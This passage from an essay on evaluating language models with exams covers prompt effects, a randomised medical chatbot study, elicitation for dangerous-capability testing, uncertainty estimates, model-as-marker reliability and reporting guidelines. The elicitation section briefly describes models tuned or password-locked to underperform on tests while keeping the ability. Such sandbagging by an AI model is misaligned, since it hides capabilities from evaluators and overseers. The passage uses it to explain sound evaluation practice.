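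Martínez also shows how the choice of prompt interacts with the choice of group. On the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 averaged 70.9% over five runs when the prompt was only "Please answer the following question". It averaged 79.5% with a prompt that mentioned the bar exam, specified the answer format and included several example questions with explained answers.

| Compared with | Percentile, minimal prompt | Percentile, tailored prompt |
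|---|---|---|
| July test takers | 70th | 95th |
| First-time test takers | 64th | 87th |
| Test takers who passed | 48th | 82nd |

The same model on the same questions can therefore look slightly below average or better than 19 people in 20. The tailored prompt is arguably fairer for comparing the model with candidates, because candidates know they are taking the bar exam, know its format and usually practise on sample questions. Martínez built the tailored prompt from the settings that had scored highest in an earlier round, but those settings had all scored between 75.0% and 76.6%, so choosing the best of them can't explain much of the gain.

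### What do ordinary users get?

Giving the model the same information as the candidates makes it a better stand-in for a candidate, but it doesn't show what results people get when they use the model themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured those results in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they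 would normally use at home, mostly web search and their own knowledge.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios straight to the models. The table shows the results in percent.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8 | 55.5 |
| People using these models | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

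People using a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

The transcripts show that relevant conditions were lost at two stages. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. Users had often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The larger loss came afterwards, as only about a third of users' final answers included a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct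 ones.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it named at least one relevant condition. This favours long lists, and users named only 1.33 conditions on average. List length can't explain the drop in correct actions, because everyone chose one of five options.

It is fair to attribute these failures to the users rather than the models if the claim is about what the models know. But users' mistakes are part of the result when the claim is about what the public gets, much as a drug trial counts patients who forget their pills.

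Testing real people is slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked two substitutes. First, they gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Second, they had a language model play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did. A researcher who types the follow-up messages is probably an even worse substitute, because they know the subject and often the answer.

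The three chatbots date from 2024, and the participants were acting out a scenario instead of worrying about their own symptoms. A newer model might get the missing facts by asking better questions. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results for users. Their design is still the right one for measuring how a chatbot affects the people who use it, and it would work for exams too. A researcher who wants to know how ChatGPT affects students' marks has to give it to some students and not to others.

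### The most a model can do

Exam researchers worry that giving a model too much help will make it look better than it is. People who test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, worry about giving too little help, because the model then looks harmless and the developer may release it without the necessary protections.

In its guidelines, METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, advises testers to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement, for three reasons. Someone may steal the model or retrain it. If millions of people use it, some will try many clever prompts, and no tester can predict how well the best will work. The developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping most of the ability behind them.

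The UK government's AI Security Institute likewise says in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that prompting, tools and other techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. The institute also uses elicitation to model different kinds of attacker, because a lone amateur and a well-funded group differ in prompting skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can buy.

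Similar language appears in the rules that developers accept. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities as a common feature of developers' safety policies. In Europe, developers can sign a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

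Time and computing budgets matter as much as wording. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a tester gave Claude Opus 4.5 8 million tokens for each task. Its score with the coding tool Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by that limit, so the tester repeated the measurement with 32 million.

There are two good objections to maximum elicitation. The first is that it can measure a level of performance nobody will ever see, because no real user would put in that much effort. Testers can answer this, at least for dangerous abilities, by matching their effort to that of a specific attacker. The second is that nobody can prove they have found the maximum. METR accepts this and asks testers to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, since another team that tried a hundred strategies might find one that works. A score from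 this kind of test is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

METR also suggests a way to check how well a tester elicits a model's abilities. Someone trains a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret password, then runs the whole test without the password. If the score is much lower than with the password, the elicitation has missed an ability the model is known to have.

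### Where help becomes part of the answer

Even a tester who wants to find the most a model can do may give it too much help. To decide how much help is acceptable, METR separates spurious failures, which a simple, general fix would remove, from real ones, which have no obvious fix. Refusing a task that the model could do is a spurious failure, and so is not knowing today's date or how a tool works, because the tester could add the same few sentences to every prompt. Reasoning wrongly about a difficult concept is a real failure, and so is lacking a fact or hint that only one task needs.

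ChatGPT's failure on the COVID-19 question in the Hong Kong exams looks spurious, because it wrote an essay when asked more directly. Failing to notice that a problem question raises an issue of misrepresentation would be a real failure, because the fix is to mention misrepresentation in the prompt, which doesn't help with any other question.

METR also treats spurious and real failures differently. Testers may repair spurious failures during the final test, or even count those runs as successes. They may work on real failures only with a separate set of practice tasks, which avoids the winner's curse. They must leave any real failures in the final test uncorrected.

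Repairing only failures still pushes the score upwards, as retrying only wrong answers does. METR wants that bias because it is looking for an upper estimate of the danger, and its rules make it much harder to throw out a suspicious success. An exam researcher who used the procedure to compare a model with students would give the model an advantage, since nobody goes through the students' scripts to forgive their misreadings. METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses and had not run a full evaluation with them before publishing them.

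### Two questions to ask about any tactic

If using a tactic requires knowing the correct answer, the score partly measures the person who supplied the help. If the intended user wouldn't use the tactic, the score describes a situation that won't arise. The table applies both criteria to tactics for a law exam.

| Tactic | Possible without the answer? | Who would use it? |
|---|---|---|
| State the course, country and word limit | Yes | Anyone who knows the exam |
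| Paste in the whole lecture course | Yes | Students on the course |
| Paste in only the relevant slide | No | Someone who has already spotted the issue |
| Name the issues in the problem | No | Someone who has solved part of the problem |
| Ask "Are you sure?" after every answer | Yes | Some ordinary users |
| Ask "Are you sure?" only after errors | No | Someone with the answer key |
| Take a majority vote over several runs | Yes | A determined user |

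When a model is compared with candidates, the second question becomes whether the candidates had the same help. Telling the model which course the exam is for is fair, because candidates know this too. Taking a majority vote over several of the model's answers is debatable. Each candidate submits only one script, but a model that votes within its time limit also produces only one.

The answer to the first question can depend on the subject. Someone who asks a model for a computer program can run it, see that it fails and ask again, even without knowing how to write it. Retrying after an error is ordinary for that user, so a score that counts a task as solved if any of several attempts is correct may be realistic. A client who asks whether a contract is valid cannot check the answer in this way.

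A tactic that requires no knowledge of the subject can still produce a misleading score. Someone who had never studied law could run a prompt that combines lecture notes, worked examples and a vote over twenty answers. But most students wouldn't bother, so the score is weak evidence of what a typical student would hand in.

### One exam, six marks

In this invented example, researchers test a model on a closed-book contract law exam with a pass mark of 50. The students who took it averaged 62. Blind markers grade the model's answers from many runs, and the researchers average the marks.

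| How the researchers obtained the answers | Mark |
|---|---|
| The question paper alone | 54 |
| The paper, plus the course, country, format and time limit | 63 |
| Members of the public with web search but no chatbot | 45 |
| Similar members of the public using the model | 49 |
| Lecture notes and a prompt developed on past papers | 74 |
| The same, with the issues in each question named | 86 |

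Each claim has its own correct and incorrect readings.

| Claim | Correct reading | Incorrect reading |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with candidates | With the information that candidates had about the exam, the model did about as well as the average student. | The model beats the average student by 12 marks. |
| What ordinary users get | Using the model raised people's marks by 4, and on average they still failed. | Anyone with the model can pass. |
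| The most the model can do | With lecture notes and a good prompt, the model can score at least 74. | The model can't score more than 74, or it can score 86 by itself. |

The mark of 54 is what someone would get by pasting in the exam paper and copying out the reply. It does not show that the model is 8 marks worse than the students, because the model scored 9 marks higher when the researchers told it which exam it was taking.

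The score of 86 is also useful, as long as it isn't reported as the model's exam mark. The researchers named the issues and changed nothing else, so the 12 extra marks show roughly how much the model loses by missing issues or giving them too little attention. A lawyer who can spot the issues without help might get answers of that quality from the model, but a client who doesn't know that the problem involves misrepresentation would not.

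## How should an exam study choose, test and report its prompts?

Several of the studies described so far went wrong because the researchers made decisions after seeing the model's answers. They reworded only the questions the model had missed, retried only its errors, or reported the best of several prompts. Researchers can prevent most of these problems by deciding before the exam which prompts to use, when to reword or retry a question, and which scores to report.

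### Planning the prompts

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model compares with students on a contract law exam, and whether asking for references raises its mark. To compare the model with students, the researcher needs a prompt that states what every student knew, such as the course, the country and the time limit. The researcher then needs a second prompt that adds only the request for references, run with the same search setting as the first.

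The researcher writes and tests the prompts with past papers, then uses them unchanged in the real exam. In *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) suggest calling these past questions "prompt development data" and advise against "training data", because adjusting a prompt doesn't change the model.

The plan also needs a retry rule. For example, the researcher could repeat a question once if the model returns nothing, refuses, or gives a reply that can't be marked, and otherwise count the first answer. The researcher can apply this rule without the answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI benchmarks, also recommends allowing retries when a test demands a strict answer format, to separate trouble with the format from trouble with the task.

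If the researcher also wants to test the effect of asking for more detail, the study needs four prompts: one that asks for neither references nor more detail, one that asks only for references, one that asks only for more detail, and one that asks for both. Comparing the four shows whether asking for references adds less to the score when the answer is already long.

Researchers should test every prompt on the same questions. Suppose asking for detail turns 10% of all answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, which raises the score from 70% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 460 questions, each answered under both prompts. If each prompt had different questions, the researcher would need about 1,250 per prompt. Many exam papers have fewer than 460 questions, so the researcher may have to combine papers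 from several years.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used three runs because a single run can't measure how much the answers vary by chance. Each run should start in a fresh conversation. Park and colleagues recommend sending standalone questions through an API, a connection that lets a program query the model directly. On a chat website, hidden instructions or a memory of previous sessions can affect the answer.

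Markers of written answers should not know which scripts came from the model or which prompt produced them. Alimardani's handwritten booklets hid which scripts came from the model. Hiding the prompt is harder in a test of references, because the marker can see whether a script contains them.

Finally, the researcher should keep every reply, including discarded ones, and record the date, settings and exact model version. According to Park and colleagues, the name "gpt-4o" on a chat website could refer to any of at least three versions.

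### Dividing the uncertainty

A model's score could have been different with a different set of questions, another reasonable wording or a second run. Generalizability theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates how much each of these contributes to the uncertainty in the score and predicts how much that uncertainty would fall with more questions, prompts or runs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply the method to language models.

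Suppose a model's true score is 70%, averaged over all the questions and prompts that the researcher could reasonably have used. The scores of individual prompts vary around this with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The researcher divides n questions evenly among k prompts and collects one answer per question. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

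SE = √(0.7 × 0.3/n + 0.03²/k)

The table gives the result in percentage points.

| | One prompt | Ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 questions | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With 100 questions, most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of questions, so using ten prompts helps only a little. With 1,000 questions and one prompt, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompt. Adding more questions could not bring the standard error below 3 points, because every answer would still depend on the same wording.

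The researcher can also ask every question under every prompt and repeat each combination in m runs. This requires a longer formula:

SE² = D/n + P/k + I/(nk) + R/(nkm)

D is the variance from differences in question difficulty, and P is the variance between the prompts' overall scores. I is the variance that arises when a prompt helps on some questions and hurts on others, and R is the variance between runs. Suppose that P is 0.0009, as before, and that D is 0.12, I is 0.06 and R is 0.03. The table shows four ways to allocate 1,000 answers.

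| Design | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| 100 questions, one prompt, ten runs | 5.2 |
| 100 questions, ten prompts, one run | 3.7 |
| 1,000 questions, one prompt, one run | 3.3 |
| 1,000 questions divided among ten prompts, one run | 1.7 |

Repeating one prompt ten times barely improves on the 5.5 points from a single run. Repeats are still necessary for estimating R, but a few are enough.

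The right standard error also depends on the claim. For a claim about contract law exams in general, the standard error with ten prompts is 3.7 points. If the researcher only wants to know how the model does on these 100 questions, it falls to 1.3 points, because the questions are fixed and differences in their difficulty no longer count as error.

Prompts sometimes matter less. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared a plain prompt, a step-by-step prompt and one that imitated retrieving documents, and found that the choice of prompt contributed little variance compared with other sources. A researcher can run a small pilot on past exam papers to see how much the prompt matters before paying to test many prompts.

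### Estimating the spread over a hundred prompts

Running 100 prompts on a large test is expensive. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, a method that estimates the results from a small share of the answers.

Imagine a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each question. The researcher collects answers for a few cells, chosen so that every prompt and every question appears about equally often. A statistical model then estimates the chance of a correct answer in each empty cell. In its simplest form, the chance for prompt i and question j is

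P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where θᵢ is higher for a more effective prompt and βⱼ is higher for a harder question. A prompt with θ = 0.5 has an 82% chance on an easy question with β = −1, and a 38% chance on a hard one with β = 1. The program combines the observed answers with the estimates to get a score for each prompt, and these scores show the spread. More elaborate versions also use the prompts' text, so that similar prompts inform each other's estimates.

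Polo and colleagues tested the method on MMLU with 100 prompt templates and 15 open-weight models. Testing a model on every question in a single subject with every template takes roughly 25,000 answers. They could estimate the median prompt's score accurately from 200, but needed more to estimate the highest and lowest scores.

The templates made little difference to scores averaged over all 57 subjects, and the same model came first under every template. Within a subject, however, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart for most models. Some of that gap is due to chance, because a subject has only about 250 questions and the best and worst of 100 results can be far apart even when chance affects each result only slightly. But an exam usually covers one subject, so the variation within subjects is more relevant than the average.

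Running ten prompts on a 100-question multiple-choice exam requires only 1,000 answers, so the researcher can collect them all. PromptEval is more useful for large tests. It can't help with an exam of four essays, because its statistical model needs data from many questions. It also doesn't determine which prompts belong in the set, a question Polo and colleagues leave open.

### Mean, worst case or best case?

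If every prompt gives the same information, the mean or median score across prompts is the natural figure for comparing a model with candidates. There is no reason to treat any one wording as the fair one, and either figure keeps a single unlucky phrase from deciding the result.

The lowest scores across prompts matter to someone who has to rely on the model regardless of what users type. Polo and colleagues suggest reporting the 5th percentile of scores across prompts, as a guide to what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get. This is more stable than the single lowest score, which tends to fall as the researcher tries more prompts. However, it only measures the effect of wording, and real users also leave out facts.

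They suggest using the score that 95% of prompts fall below to estimate what an expert prompt writer could achieve. I think this is too low for a claim about the most a model can do, because an expert would write new prompts instead of picking from a fixed list. Researchers who make that claim should develop the strongest prompt they can on past exam papers, then score it on fresh questions to avoid the winner's curse.

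### Rewording the marker's instructions

When a language model marks the answers, its instructions are also a prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) tested five models as markers, using the original instructions and four human-checked paraphrases for each marking task.

When a model marked the same answers five times with the same instructions and almost no randomness, its agreement with itself was .89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Across five wordings of the instructions, agreement averaged .40 in the paper's main table, although the text also gives .24. Human annotators using the same wordings reached .80. Raising the temperature to 0.7 lowered the model's agreement under fixed instructions to .39, so randomness can reduce agreement as much as rewording does.

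The researchers also had a model mark the work of four other models, and ranked those four under each wording. When the marking model judged whether answers to reading questions were correct, the models' positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings. GPT-4o ranged from first to third place, and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. On one of the dialogue tasks, the ranking never changed.

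Models with nearly equal scores can swap places after a tiny change, so such reversals don't show that a large lead is unreliable. Polo and colleagues chose four models of similar ability for a comparable test with 100 wordings, and the ranking changed in 36% of the wordings. An exam study faces the same problem when a model scores close to the pass mark or to the student average.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the original instructions and the best paraphrase matched human scores almost equally well on three sets of answers. Averaging the marks from all five wordings raised the correlation with human scores from .42–.49 to about .55. The researchers did not compare this with averaging five marks from a single wording, so some of the gain may come from marking each answer five times.

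Kishore shows how to plan such marking with artificial data. Three models mark 120 short written requests using four versions of the instructions. The reliability of a single mark is only .74 when differences between models and versions count as error, even though repeated marks from one model with one version agree at .93. Five repeats raise the reliability to .78, while four marks, from two models using two versions each, raise it to .88. Kishore chose the variances, so real models may behave differently.

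If a marker favours one model's style, adding exam questions doesn't help, because the bias affects every question. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that only more markers can reduce this error. But several markers can share a bias. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the data, and neither the reliability figures nor a correlation of .88 with human marks revealed it. It appeared only in a direct check of whether the models marked longer answers more generously than people did.

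### What published studies leave out

Readers can't judge any of this unless researchers publish their prompts, and many don't. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published between late 2022 and the end of 2024. The table shows how many reported each item.

| Item | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Full prompts | 41.1% |
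| Part of the prompts | 32.9% |
| Exact model version | 27.6% |
| Date of access | 35.8% |
| Number of attempts | 22.8% |

Failing to report the number of attempts is especially serious because readers can't tell whether the researchers retried wrong answers. Of the 51 studies known to have repeated their questions, nine did not explain how they combined the results.

Most of these studies did not use exams, but reviews of exam studies found similar gaps. *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2024) examined 45 studies. More than half did not report exact test dates, and more than half did not report whether they started a new chat for each question.

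Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*, found that 5 of 14 studies did not disclose their prompts. Only three stated the temperature. Two of those used a chat website and reported 0.7, although such sites normally don't let users set the temperature. Those two studies may have reported an assumed default.

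Reviewers can miss these gaps too. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes the prompting in 40 of 41 studies only as "zero-shot", meaning that the prompt contained no worked examples, and rates all 41 as having a low risk of bias from prompting. One of the 40 is the Peruvian study by Flores-Cohaila and colleagues, which used three question formats and retries that the label does not describe.

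### What the reporting guidelines require

Medical researchers have written several guidelines for reporting such studies. The most specific about prompts is MI-CLEAR-LLM, which Park and colleagues updated in 2025. It covers studies of how accurately language models perform medical tasks, and it asks authors to report:

- the exact text of representative prompts, ready to copy and paste, and ideally all the prompts
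- how they developed the prompts, including the number of rounds and the versions they rejected
- whether they entered the questions separately or in one conversation
- the temperature and similar settings, the number of attempts, and how and why they combined the answers
- any overlap between the test questions and the material used to train or adapt the model

Park and colleagues justify requiring the exact text of prompts by citing a radiology study in which otherwise similar instructions produced substantially different outputs depending on whether they used "Calculate" or "Determine".

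CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, applies to studies of chatbots that give health advice. Its 12 items include how the researchers chose or developed the prompts, when and where they entered the queries, and whether patients or the public took part, according to a summary on the UBC Wiki. TRIPOD-LLM, published in July 2024, extends an older guideline for medical prediction models. It covers a study more broadly, including data, prompting, code sharing and the setting where people would use the model. A newer checklist is *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, by Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen (2026).

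Some researchers do follow the guidelines. For example, *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (2026) includes a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist that shows where the paper covers each item. But Suh and colleagues found that the share of radiology studies with full prompts was lower after TRIPOD-LLM appeared (30.3%) than before (51.6%). This is a poor test of the guideline, because the later studies came out within about five months of it, when much of the work was probably already done. In 2026, *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* still found full prompts in none of the eight studies it reviewed, and only one of them cited a reporting guideline.

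A study can report its methods fully and still be poorly designed. For example, a researcher could retry only the wrong answers, describe this accurately and satisfy the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist. The checklist also has no item about which claim the score supports.

With 29 experts, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 AI benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 78% defined the ability in question, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

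About 38% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used human exams or other existing material. They warn that an exam written for people may omit what is hard for a model. For instance, a mathematics exam taken without calculators uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Human exams also rarely repeat a question in different words, and the researchers recommend adding such variations.

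### A checklist for reading an exam study

A study that falls short on one of these points may still support a narrower claim than the one it makes.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What does the score claim to describe? | The paper moves from "passed the exam" to "can do the job". |
| Can you copy the prompts? | The paper gives a label such as "zero-shot" instead of the text. |
| Did the prompt contain part of the answer? | It names an issue or a step that candidates had to find. |
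| Who got a second try? | The researchers repeated or reworded only the wrong answers. |
| Where did the prompt come from? | The researchers chose it by its score on the same exam. |
| What differs between the prompts compared? | Several tactics change at once. |
| How certain is the score? | The paper gives one percentage from one run, with no margin of error. |
| Who marked the answers? | A single marker knew which were the model's, or a model marked them under one set of instructions. |
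| Which system took the exam? | The paper says "ChatGPT" without a version, a date or the search setting. |
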